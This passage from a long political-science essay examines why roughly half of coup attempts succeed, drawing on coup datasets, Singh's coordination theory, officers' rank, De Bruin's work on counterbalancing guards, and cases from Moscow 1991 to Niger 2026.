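Requiring a coup to last longer lowers the success rate, and recent African coups suggest by how much. Between 2020 and 2024, nine of 15 attempts succeeded under the seven-day rule (60%). But the officer who took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 lost it to another coup that September. In Mali, the coup of August 2020 led to the appointment of an interim president, and soldiers removed him about nine months after that coup. If a success had to last a year, only seven of the 15 attempts would qualify (47%). The Malian case is doubtful, because Colonel Assimi Goïta led both coups there and arguably never lost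 control. Counting his first coup as a lasting success gives eight of 15 (53%).

Two of the nine successes therefore collapsed within a year, or one if Goïta's first coup counts as lasting. If two in nine successful coups from 1950 to 2010 had collapsed that quickly, the Powell–Thyne rate would fall from 49.7% to about 39%. Nine coups are far too few to establish that share, so the 39% is only an illustration.

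Coup leaders who survive the first months may not be in unusual danger afterwards. Zhu compared leaders who came to power by regular means or by a coup with leaders who prolonged their rule through a self-coup. Among those who lasted at least 180 days, Zhu found no significant difference in how long they stayed in power. The type of regime mattered more. Leaders of military and personalist regimes, where the armed forces or one individual holds power, faced a higher risk of removal than leaders of regimes with a dominant party. The comparison leaves out leaders who fell in the first six months, when a stricter rule for counting success would turn many successes into failures.

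Time in office is also an imperfect measure of success, because some coup-makers leave by choice. Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in June 1979 and handed it to an elected government that September. A one-year rule would count the 1979 coup as a failure, although nobody forced him out.

### Replacing the leader or the regime

Some coup-makers want to replace only the leader, while others want to replace everyone around him as well. Kim and Sudduth counted both types in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, using data from the compilers of Colpus. They call the first type reshuffling coups. Their example is Argentina's coups of the early 1970s, which replaced only the heads of the junta. The second type are regime-change coups, such as those in which officers overthrew the monarchies of Egypt in 1952 and Libya in 1969. Of 310 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1946 and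 2010, 193 (62%) were regime-change coups and 117 (38%) were reshuffling coups.

More than a third of the attempts therefore could not have replaced the regime even if they had succeeded. If half of each type succeeded, about 97 of the 310 attempts, or 31%, would have brought down a regime.

The two types may not succeed equally often. Kim and Sudduth point out that members of the ruling group, who already hold key positions, usually carry out reshuffling coups. Those who want to overthrow the regime usually come from outside the group. Dictators often post officers they distrust far from the capital, which should make a coup harder to carry out. If regime-change coups succeeded only 40% of the time, 25% of all coup attempts would bring down a regime.

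Success rates by type are less reliable than the overall rate, because researchers have to guess the type of a failed coup. Anyone can see who holds power after a successful coup, but classifying a failed one means judging what the plotters would have done had they won, and plotters have reasons to hide their aims. The Center for Systemic Peace avoids this problem by classifying only successful coups. It marks those after which central authority nearly collapsed or the country's score on Polity, a scale of how democratic a government is, fell by at least six points. The marker shows which coups did the most damage to political institutions, but it has no matching category for failures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

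A change in the mix of types can also shift the overall rate, even if neither type has become easier or harder. Kim and Sudduth found that dictatorships with a ruling party and a legislature had fewer reshuffling attempts but no fewer regime-change attempts. If reshuffling coups succeed 60% of the time and regime-change coups 44%, the historical mix, in which 38% of attempts are reshuffling coups, gives an overall rate of 50%. If that share fell to 20%, the overall rate would be 47%. A change of that size would be too small to detect in a few decades of data.

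### Which choices matter most

The table compares the effect of each choice. The starting rates differ because the calculations use different datasets and periods.

| Change to the rules | Rate before | Rate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the Soviet coup of 1991 as a success | 49.7% | 49.9% | +0.2 |
| Add Zhu's 83 self-coups | 49.8% | 53.7% | +4 |
| Add the 171 events without evidence, adjusted for definition | 49.7% | 42.5% | −7 |
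| Add the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies | 53.6% | 40.7% | −13 |
| Require a year in power (Africa, 2020 to 2024) | 60% | 47% | −13 |
| Require a change of regime (dictatorships, if half of each type succeed) | 50% | 31% | −19 |

The figure changes most when researchers count plots or set a stricter standard for success. The share of coup plots that give the plotters lasting power, or that produce a new regime, is probably well below half, though the data don't support a precise figure. Disputes over self-coups and the exact number of days a leader must be out of power matter much less. The objection is therefore right that the meaning of "half" depends on what is counted, but the figure isn't arbitrary. When soldiers or officials openly move against the head of their government, they remove him for at least a week about half the time, and even a pessimistic allowance for unrecorded failures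 leaves that rate above 40%.

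## The view that success depends on whom soldiers expect to win

A coup usually begins when a small part of the army moves against the government while the rest stays in barracks, armed and poorly informed. The plotters are rarely strong enough to defeat the rest of the army, so the outcome depends on what those other soldiers do. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most of them want above all to be on the winning side, so they go along with whichever side they expect to win. Because they make up most of the army, what they expect tends to happen. If Singh is right, coups succeed about half the time because plotters manage to persuade the rest of the army about half the time that they have won.

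### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh rejects two older accounts of why coups succeed. In the first, a coup is a battle, and the stronger side wins. In the second, it is a kind of election among armed men, and the side with the more popular cause wins.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of Singh's book by the historian Danny Orbach, links the battle view to Edward Luttwak, whose handbook stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Singh objects that the two sides in a coup don't behave like enemies in a war. Both want to rule the country, so neither wants to ruin it, and the side that is losing usually surrenders or flees. This would explain why most coups are bloodless. Luttwak's position is closer to Singh's than this contrast suggests. In the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, he describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and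 adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much.

Singh argues against the election view using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, many of them in Ghana. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. In a Democracy Paradox interview, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he recalls officers who backed the side they liked less because it was starting to win and they feared a civil war. This testimony calls for some caution, because an officer who joined the winners has a reason to say he did it for the good of the country. Singh also told the interviewer that he could not establish why coup-makers had acted, even after talking to some of them for about six hours.

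Public opinion is also a poor guide to whether soldiers will act. A reviewer for the political science site Good Authority once argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed most citizens rejected military rule. After an exchange with Singh, she conceded such surveys were the wrong evidence.

Singh instead treats coups as coordination games, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". In driving, for example, hardly anyone cares whether cars keep to the left or the right, but everyone wants to be on the same side as the other drivers. Soldiers do care who governs, which makes coordination harder, but they have far more to lose from choosing differently from their colleagues.

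### One officer's choice

Consider a colonel who is a fence-sitter, meaning that he waits to see which side is winning before he chooses one. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 1 to him and being on the losing side is worth −3, because losers go to prison or worse. If he wins on the coup's side, he also gets a bonus *s*, which is positive if he sympathises with the plotters and negative if he dislikes them. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from Singh.)

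Let *p* be the chance that the coup wins, as the colonel sees it. On average, joining the coup gives him

*p*(1 + *s*) − 3(1 − *p*) = (4 + *s*)*p* − 3

and staying loyal gives him

(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 1 − 4*p*.

Joining is better when *p* is greater than 4 / (8 + *s*). A colonel who doesn't care who governs (*s* = 0) joins if he thinks the coup has a better than even chance of succeeding. A sympathiser with *s* = 1 joins if *p* is above 0.44, and an opponent with *s* = −1 joins if it is above 0.57.

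The sympathiser and the opponent therefore act differently only when the coup's chance of success is between 44% and 57%. Below that range, the sympathiser stays loyal to a government he would like to see fall, and above it, the opponent joins a coup he dislikes. The colonel's political preference is worth as much to him as being on the winning side, but the penalty for losing outweighs it, as the table shows.

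| Value of being on the losing side | Sympathiser joins above | Opponent joins above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Never joins |
| −3 | 44% | 57% |
| −9 | 48% | 53% |

If losing costs nothing, officers can follow their politics. If it may cost them their lives, nearly all of them follow the odds.

Suppose the army has ten such colonels, five who sympathise with the coup and five who oppose it. If all ten think the coup has a 42% chance of succeeding, none joins, although half of them want it to succeed. If a convincing broadcast raises their estimate to 60%, all ten join.

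The colonels' choices also help decide who wins, so their estimates can be self-fulfilling. According to Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh models this with a game called the battle of the sexes. A couple prefer different evenings out, but each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone. The table applies this game to one sympathiser and one opponent, assuming that if they choose different sides, they fight and both lose. The sympathiser's payoff comes first in each cell.

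| | Opponent joins | Opponent stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **Sympathiser joins** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |
| **Sympathiser stays loyal** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

If both officers join the coup, neither gains by switching sides alone, and the same is true if both stay loyal. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the officers' preferences don't determine which one they reach. To coordinate, they need a signal that both can see and that each knows the other has seen.

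An army full of fanatical opponents would not behave as Singh describes, because a soldier with *s* at −4 or below never joins, whatever the odds. The game also doesn't explain why coups succeed about half the time, although it does explain why an army tends to move as a block. It is consistent with plotters winning the contest over expectations in anywhere from one attempt out of ten to nine out of ten.

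The two sides may also punish losers differently. If the plotters would treat loyalists more harshly than the government would treat rebels, say a payoff of −5 against −3, a neutral colonel needs to see only a 40% chance of success to join, instead of 50%. In the formal model in Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026), the threat of a purge makes undecided officers choose a side sooner, and a reputation for savagery helps the plotters up to a point. Beyond that point, officers fear the future junta so much that joining it no longer seems worthwhile.

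### How plotters create the expectation

How a plotter can persuade the rest of the army depends on the plotter's rank. Singh divides coups into three levels. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Anyone from an enlisted man to a captain may lead a coup from the bottom.

Generals can make soldiers expect a coup to succeed by using the army's ordinary meetings and orders. They call a meeting, announce that the president has to go, and let each commander see that nobody in the room objects. They can then send orders down the chain of command, and each subordinate has good reason to think that his colleagues are obeying them too. In Brazil in 1969, the three service chiefs removed the ailing President Costa e Silva in a coup of this type.

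A colonel can't summon the high command, but he has troops. He can put tanks at the crossroads and soldiers in the ministries, and hope other commanders conclude that the coup is well advanced. A captain or sergeant has little authority outside his own unit, so he depends most on seizing a broadcasting station and speaking to the whole army at once. Muammar al-Gaddafi was a little-known army captain when he overthrew the Libyan monarchy in 1969.

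Broadcasting is useful at every level because an officer who hears the announcement knows that other officers are hearing it too. Singh argues that plotters should use the broadcast to say that they have already won and that nearly all the army supports them, rather than to air their grievances. He calls this "making a fact". In his account, Hugo Chávez's coup attempt against the Venezuelan president Carlos Andrés Pérez had wide support but failed because the plotters put out a garbled message.

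Previous coups also affect expectations. Singh told Democracy Paradox that if the last coup succeeded, officers think the next one may succeed too and expect their colleagues to think the same. This would fit Burkina Faso's nine successes in ten attempts, although such a record could also arise by chance. Rabinowitz doubts that the effect is strong, because officers can easily blame past failures on the incompetence of earlier plotters, especially if they respect the new plot's leader.

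### Success by rank

Singh tested his theory on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 (50.5%) succeeded. To count as a success, a coup had to meet the seven-day rule and produce a substantively different government (definition quoted in full in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). Singh then used regressions to relate the outcomes to economic, political and military factors. One of several versions compared attempts only within the same country, so that lasting differences between countries couldn't produce the result. The main findings were that coups led by higher ranks succeeded more often, as did coups in countries where earlier ones had succeeded.

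Of Singh's 471 attempts, 197 came from the middle or the bottom of the military. He assigned no level to another 118, a quarter of the total, because he could not identify the leaders or because they came from several ranks. That leaves 156 from the top. The leaders of a successful coup become famous, so most attempts with unknown leaders probably failed. If so, leaving them out would make coups at one or more levels look more successful than they were.

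Two later datasets cover more of the attempts. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, classify 477 military coup attempts by the leaders' political position. Elite officers belong to the ruling group, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a junta. All other officers, even generals, are combat officers. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, whose full article is part of Eschenauer-Engler's doctoral thesis, *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (2023), classify leaders by military rank instead. They treat colonels as senior officers in armies that have no generals, as in Mauritania, where colonels and lieutenant colonels led all six coups between 1978 and 2005.

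| Dataset | Leaders | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950 to 2017 | Elite officers | 191 | 76% |
| | Combat officers | 286 | 29% |
| Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 1950 to 2020 | Senior officers | About 205 | About 60 to 70% (estimate) |
| | Mid-ranking and junior officers | About 210 | 36% |
| | Civilians | 35 | About half |

Eschenauer-Engler and Herre report that senior officers were the most likely to succeed. The estimate in the table assumes that half of the 474 attempts succeeded, as in the Powell–Thyne dataset, which the cases come from. The range allows for the 22 attempts whose leaders are unknown.

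These differences are much larger than those between regions or decades. The estimated chance of success should rise from about a half to about three quarters if the defence minister is leading the coup, and fall to about 30% if the leader is a colonel outside the ruling group.

The gap between elite and combat officers is also wider than the gap between senior and lower ranks. The two datasets differ mainly in how they classify senior officers without political power. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre assign 51 coups to senior officers, while Albrecht and colleagues assign the same coups to combat officers. The wider gap suggests that a seat in the ruling group helps a plotter more than rank does. Egypt had a combat officers' coup in 1952 and an elite officers' coup in 1954. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led the first from outside the ruling group, although a general was among the plotters. By 1954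 he was a member of the junta, and he moved against that same general without having risen in rank to match.

An overall rate near one half is therefore an average of two very different rates. Elite officers led 40% of attempts and succeeded in 76% of them, while combat officers led 60% and succeeded in 29%, which gives an overall rate of 48%. Since 2000, combat officers have led 36 of 54 attempts, or two thirds. If each group's success rate stayed the same, this shift would lower the overall rate to about 45%.

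Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's dataset points the opposite way. In it, coups by junior officers have almost disappeared since the 1980s and those by mid-ranking officers since the late 1990s, which should have raised the overall success rate. Part of the disagreement must come from generals without political power, who count as combat officers in one dataset and as senior officers in the other. The trend in rank may not have lasted beyond 2020, when the data stop. A lieutenant colonel took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022.

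### Moscow, August 1991

Singh uses the Soviet coup of August 1991 as a hard test for his theory because the plotters had the support of the armed forces' senior officers and controlled far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. The battle view implies that the plotters should have won easily.

According to Orbach's summary, Yeltsin's side won the contest over information instead. It spread the message, much of it false, that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The public, the army and eventually the plotters themselves came to believe this. The plotters had planned to storm the parliament, but they called off the assault at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would refuse. The coup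 collapsed soon afterwards.

In the colonel's calculation, Yeltsin lowered *p* for everyone at once, including the men who had started the coup. The case shows that controlling more force at the start doesn't guarantee success. It is less clear that the plotters were mistaken about their troops, because they never gave the final order and nobody knows how many soldiers would have obeyed it. If most would have refused, the plotters judged their real strength correctly, and the rumours were already true.

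### Benin, December 2025

The coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 began from almost the opposite position. Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri led a dozen or so soldiers, according to an article in Modern Ghana by John Chin of the Colpus dataset. They captured the national television station and broadcast from it, occupied a military camp, and took the army's two most senior officers hostage. They had done much of what, according to Singh's theory, plotters should do, because they held the main channel of information and had removed the people best placed to give contrary orders.

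President Patrice Talon's government then asked twice for foreign help. Nigeria sent fighter jets, and the West African regional bloc Ecowas deployed part of its standby force. Chin thinks that after this, anyone still undecided concluded that the loyalists would win. The authorities arrested only 14 people, and a few plotters escaped.

This fits both the coordination game and the battle view, because the intervention changed what officers expected and also gave the government's side jets. Ecowas had threatened to intervene after the July 2023 coup in Niger but never did, and that coup succeeded. The contrast suggests that visible force persuades soldiers better than announcements do, although two cases can't establish this.

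The intervention may also have mattered less than it seems. Fourteen people were arrested, which suggests that few soldiers had joined Tigri before it. He led a small coup from the middle ranks, and the country had not had an attempt since January 1975, so officers had no recent success to make them expect this one to work.

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 also shows the limits of seizing a station. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, but they didn't capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer use one television channel to present their victory as settled when so many others exist. Luttwak makes the same point about radio in his revised preface.

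Both cases are consistent with the theory that expectations decide coups, but they show that a broadcast is a weaker way to create those expectations than it used to be, particularly when the ruler remains free to contradict it. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups between 1950 and 2017, found that plotters who captured the incumbent were significantly more likely to succeed. Capture silences the person who can best show that the government is still in place. It may also just be a sign that the plotters were strong enough to reach him.

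### Whether expectations only follow strength

Most of the evidence is ambiguous in this way. Officers who want to join the winners will look for signs of which side is stronger. If they judge correctly, the stronger side wins, as the battle view predicts, and the officers' expectations add nothing to the explanation. Mitchell Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, makes this objection to Singh's statistics, which rest on only two correlations, with rank and with past outcomes. Higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons.

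Singh argues that rank helps mainly through what he calls soft power. A general has connections and influence, and above all he can control what other officers hear, which lets him present the coup as already accomplished. The figures give this some support. Coups by colonels and majors succeed much less often than coups by generals. If the firepower at hand decided coups, colonels and majors should do well, because they command the fighting units directly, while generals mostly reach those units by giving orders to colonels. Civilians have no troops of their own, yet about half of their coups succeeded, compared with 36% for mid-ranking and junior officers. That comparison is weak, because with only 35 civilian attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

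A general's strength in a coup also depends partly on expectations. He has ten battalions only if their ten commanders obey him, and each commander is more likely to obey if he expects the others to. This weakens Sutton's objection, but it also makes Singh's theory harder to test, because almost any outcome can be described as a change in what soldiers expected.

The best tests of this view are cases in which the signals conflicted with soldiers' underlying loyalties. Rabinowitz thinks that one of Singh's own cases counts against him. In Ghana in 1967, conspirators gained control of the messages reaching the army, and in the confusion senior officers hesitated to resist. Singh treats the attempt as one that nearly succeeded through coordination. But it ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government met the plotters and arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer concludes that loyalty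 outweighed messaging. She adds that a government may have to lose its legitimacy before anyone will believe that the army has abandoned it.

Orbach makes a similar argument from two coups outside Singh's period. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several leaders and occupied much of the city centre. For the first few hours their supporters in the high command were better placed than their opponents, and undecided officers began to lean towards them. Support for the rebels collapsed when the emperor, whose authority most officers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army was with them. Once it was clear that Hitler had survived their bomb, hardly anyone believed them, because both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow a coup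 while he lived.

Orbach takes both cases as evidence against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. They can also be read as coordination. An officer in Tokyo who privately favoured the rebels still knew that his colleagues would obey the emperor, and a German general who despised Hitler still had to consider what his troops believed. On this reading, ideology mattered because it affected what each man expected others to do. This version of the theory is consistent with Orbach's examples, but it gives plotters much less power to shape expectations, because a bold announcement can't make soldiers expect an outcome that contradicts what they all know about the army.

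Singh's choice of cases makes it hard to know how often such constraints apply. Seven of his eight detailed case studies are from Ghana between 1967 and 1981, and Orbach suspects that they reflect African conditions more than coups in general. One of the seven is a 1975 self-coup by the head of the junta, which most datasets would exclude.

Eschenauer-Engler's thesis offers a broader test, using how tightly autocratic governments controlled the media between 1965 and 2010. If coups depend on information, plotters should do worse where the government dominates the media. Because researchers see an outcome only where somebody tried, she used a two-stage model that first estimates the chance of an attempt and then the chance of success. Tighter control went with fewer attempts and a lower chance of success, though the link with success appeared for regime-change coups and not for reshuffling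 coups. We would expect this difference if success depends on coordination, because insiders who want a new leader can talk to each other in private, while outsiders have to win over people they have never met.

The result is not conclusive, because governments that censor heavily may also have better informers and more reliable troops. But it is harder to explain by firepower alone than the correlation with rank, and it covers autocracies around the world rather than one country. Expectations probably have some effect of their own, especially when neither side has a clear advantage and most officers have not yet picked a side. When one side is plainly stronger, or a ruler commands real devotion, expectations mostly reflect what officers already know.

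## The view that success depends on how the state is guarded

According to the structural account of coups, who guards the ruler matters more than anything plotters do on the day. Officers know who the guards are before a coup starts, so they already know a good deal about who is likely to win. Some states are hard to seize because the ruler has armed defenders whom the plotters don't command, while others are easy because the regular army is the only serious armed force in the capital. A success rate of one half would then be an average over hard and easy targets.

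Venezuela's record suggests that coup targets differ. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an online study, lists the countries with the most attempts in the Powell–Thyne dataset.

| Country | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Argentina | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Sudan | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Haiti | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Venezuela | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Iraq | 12 | 4 | 33% |
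| Syria | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Thailand | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Ecuador | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Burundi | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Guatemala | 10 | 5 | 50% |

If every attempt were equally likely to succeed or fail, the chance of 13 failures in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one of the eleven countries would have such a run is still only about 0.3%. Venezuela's count of zero successes depends on how events are coded. The armed forces abandoned the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez during a general strike in January 1958, and a compiler could count that as a successful coup. Even with that one success, Venezuela's success rate would be far below half.

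The differences among the other ten records could easily be due to chance (χ² = 9.25, nine degrees of freedom, p = 0.41). We can't tell from Venezuela's record alone whether its rulers were well defended or its plotters were unusually weak.

### Attempts and outcomes

What makes soldiers attempt a coup may have little to do with whether they succeed. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État*, describe the decision with a formula for what a plotter can expect to gain:

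*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance of removing the ruler, *B* is the payoff if the coup succeeds, and *C* is the (negative) payoff if it fails. Plotters act if the total is better than what they have under the current ruler. A pay cut worsens life under that ruler, so an attempt becomes more likely, but the palace is no easier to take. A stronger palace guard lowers *p* directly.

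Most statistical work on coups is about attempts. Gassebner and colleagues found that scholars had proposed about a hundred causes but had not agreed on a standard model, which left researchers free to choose control variables that suited their own theories. They tested 66 of these causes using extreme-bounds analysis, which estimates a factor's effect many times, each time alongside a different set of other factors, to see whether the result holds up. They kept seven common variables in every model and added every possible combination of up to three others, which in the main version meant more than 32,000 regressions for each factor. They used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They counted a factor as robust if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimates lay on one side of zero.

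Most factors failed the test, and those that passed were mainly signs of a country already in trouble, such as slow economic growth, government crises, purges, repression and insecure property rights. Countries with few democratic neighbours also had more attempts. A previous coup raised the monthly chance of an attempt by 1.3 percentage points, before allowing for the time since that coup. This is a large effect, because at most about 1% of the months in the data contain a coup.

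Income, democracy and the characteristics of the military, including measures rulers take to prevent coups, all failed the test. Gassebner and colleagues warn that the test is very strict, so a factor that fails it may still matter. They also did not analyze whether coup attempts succeeded, so slow growth may make attempts more likely without making them more likely to succeed.

Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Curtis Bell, which found that democracy affects whether coups succeed rather than how often they occur. In theory, democracy could raise or lower the success rate. An elected president may have more legitimacy, which should help him rally support, but an autocrat can spend more on defences.

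Military spending may even have opposite effects on coup attempts and their success. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which covers coups from 1961 to 2000, Jonathan Powell reasoned that well-funded soldiers have less reason to rebel but are better able to win if they do. Like Eschenauer-Engler, he estimated attempts and outcomes together, and found that generous funding did deter attempts.

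A rising success rate for coups doesn't necessarily mean that rulers are in more danger. Suppose that extra funding halves the yearly chance of an attempt, from 6% to 3%, but raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 40% to 60%. The ruler's yearly risk of losing office to a coup then falls from 2.4% to 1.8%.

### How counterbalancing works

A ruler who counterbalances keeps some armed forces outside the regular army's command so that they can resist a coup. These forces may be a presidential guard, militarised police, secret police or a civilian militia. The army's chief of staff can order his battalions to stay in barracks or surround the palace, but he doesn't command the guard inside it.

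Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, has studied the practice in the most detail. She considers two ways it might defeat a coup, both described in *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book.

Separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate. Army commanders meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but an army general who starts visiting the head of the presidential guard may attract attention, so plotters may have to act without knowing what the guard will do.

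The guard also has good reason to fight. Plotters can promise to leave it alone, but the promise is hard to believe. A new junta would worry that the deposed ruler could use his old guard to return to power, so it would want to disband the guard or strip it of its privileges. Guardsmen who expect this are unlikely to wait and join whichever side seems to be winning, because they may lose their jobs even if they side with the winner.

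De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, to see which mechanism was at work. She found much more evidence of resistance than of failed coordination. The cases she describes in detail include attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama.

A coup that meets armed defenders may turn into a war. De Bruin compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which escalated into a civil war. Few coups end that way, but she found that the risk was higher where the ruler had an armed counterweight to the military.

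### What De Bruin measured and found

Many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced the army with other security forces and stayed in power. Such a sample can't show whether counterbalancing kept them there, because it leaves out rulers who counterbalanced and fell anyway. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that she included both outcomes. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs, to compile a dataset of the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. It records who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed, so she could identify the forces capable of resisting the army.

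De Bruin published the main results before the book, in the article *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018). She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. Those rulers did not face fewer attempts, though, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin attributes the increase to resentment among officers who lose money, status or influence to the new force.

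The type of force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no significant effect. Her case studies fit this only partly. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police, and their rulers survived. Mali's President Modibo Keita built up a militia, and the army overthrew him in 1968. But Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah lost power in 1966 after creating a presidential guard, which the statistics linked to no significant change in risk.

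Whether a new guard makes a ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the chance of an attempt. Suppose the yearly chance of an attempt is 4% and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of overthrow is 2%. If a guard cuts the success rate to 35%, the yearly risk falls to 1.4%. But if resentment raises the chance of an attempt to 6% in the first year, the risk that year is 2.1%, slightly higher than before. In general, if a guard lowers the success rate by a fraction *y*, the ruler is safer as long as attempts rise by less than *y* / (1 − *y*). Here *y* is 0.3, so the ruler is safer if attempts rise by less than about 43%.

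De Bruin's summaries differ in emphasis. She told Hamilton College that counterbalancing works in many respects, which helps explain why leaders keep using it. In *6+1 Questions*, she calls it risky and thinks it may leave regimes less secure. Both could be true if the extra attempts come mainly in the first year and the lower success rate lasts. A ruler who survives that year would then be less likely to fall to a coup than one without a guard. In the example above, the yearly risks add up to about 15% over ten years with a guard and 20% without one. The calculation leaves out the greater danger of civil war.

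### Why the studies disagree about attempts

De Bruin found no deterrent effect from counterbalancing, but Powell's 2012 article found that counterbalancing and similar measures reduced coup attempts. Powell also concluded that the characteristics of the military mattered far more than the economy, which is nearly the opposite of what Gassebner and colleagues found in 2016.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure counterbalancing. Gassebner and colleagues used the effective number of military organisations, which Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt developed. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of all troops. A country with a single army scores 1. A country with an army of 80,000 and a guard of 20,000 scores 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 1.47, and one with two equal forces scores 2.

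This measure reflects the size of a country's forces, not their location. A palace guard of 1,000 men might decide a coup, but it hardly changes the score of a country with 50,000 soldiers. A large gendarmerie scattered across the provinces raises the score a lot, even if it would arrive too late to help. Mali had about 7,350 soldiers and 7,800 paramilitaries in 2012. If the paramilitaries count as one force, its score was almost exactly 2, yet junior soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré that March. De Bruin's records of supervision and deployment should capture more of what matters in the first hours of a coup.

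Jerg Gutmann, who co-wrote the extreme-bounds study, raised the same issue in a short review of De Bruin's book. He writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, which agrees with De Bruin's result on attempts. He wanted to see how her results on success would change with other measures. Until researchers make that comparison, the finding that guards make coups fail is less secure than it would be if several measures supported it.

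### Niger, August 2026

Both of De Bruin's effects may have been at work in a coup attempt in Niger that began at Air Base 101 in the capital, Niamey, on the night of 29 August 2026. Fighting spread to the area around the airport, the presidential palace and the state broadcaster. State media blamed hundreds of disaffected soldiers, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), and forces loyal to the ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, retook the base after several hours.

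Tchiani had commanded the presidential guard for twelve years before he overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. An analysis on allAfrica (2026) describes Niger as having two armies, the guard and the rest of the military. Since 2023 the guard has received the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units in the southwest and along the borders have lost men fighting jihadists. The soldiers who rebelled in August came largely from those frontline units.

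On the structural reading, the attempt failed because Tchiani had well-armed defenders whom the rebels did not command. The 2023 coup supports this, because it succeeded when led by the guard's own commander, against whom the guard is a much weaker defence than it is against the army.

Tchiani also had foreign help in 2026, which complicates the comparison. According to the same analysis, the loyalists regained control only with the support of Russia's Africa Corps, which has 200 to 300 fighters in Niger and its headquarters just south of the air base. The Russian ambassador said Niger's government had merely asked for assistance. Alex Thurston, an American researcher, says Algeria's air force helped as well. If this help was decisive, the guard alone was not enough. The Russians acted much like a guard, since they were armed and the plotters didn't command them. But a ruler can't count on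 foreign troops to stay or to win. In April 2026, jihadists and Tuareg separatists drove the Russians out of the Malian town of Kidal.

The coup may also have failed because of the rebels' rank. Coups led from the middle and lower ranks succeed only about a third of the time, so this one would probably have failed even against a weaker guard. The loyalists also won the contest over information. The rebels had brought the fighting to the state broadcaster, but it ended up showing the arrest of dozens of very young soldiers live, so anyone still undecided could see that the loyalists were winning.

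Some of the soldiers may not have meant to take power. In an analysis for allAfrica, the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou calls the fighting an apparent attempt to seize power. He also describes a 2025 mutiny at a garrison in Termit, where soldiers angry about living conditions and shortages detained the senior officers who had flown in to negotiate. If the August rising was a similar protest, it doesn't belong in a dataset of coups. The fighting near the palace and the broadcaster makes a protest less likely, since soldiers who only want better supplies have little reason to go there.

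The guard may also have helped to cause the attempt. Powell (2017) argues that rulers who fear a coup are reluctant to send their best-protected units away from the capital, which leaves the rest of the army to fight insurgents without them. This fits Niger, where frontline soldiers had plenty of reason to resent the guard. De Bruin found that new forces provoke coup attempts, and although Niger's guard was not new, its privileges had grown since 2023. Tchiani dismissed his chief of staff on 11 September, but replacing senior officers would do little to address the soldiers' complaint, which was about who gets ammunition, rest and reinforcements.

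### Guarded because endangered

Rulers who fear a coup have the most reason to create guards, so a simple comparison of guarded and unguarded regimes may make guards appear to cause the danger that led rulers to want them.

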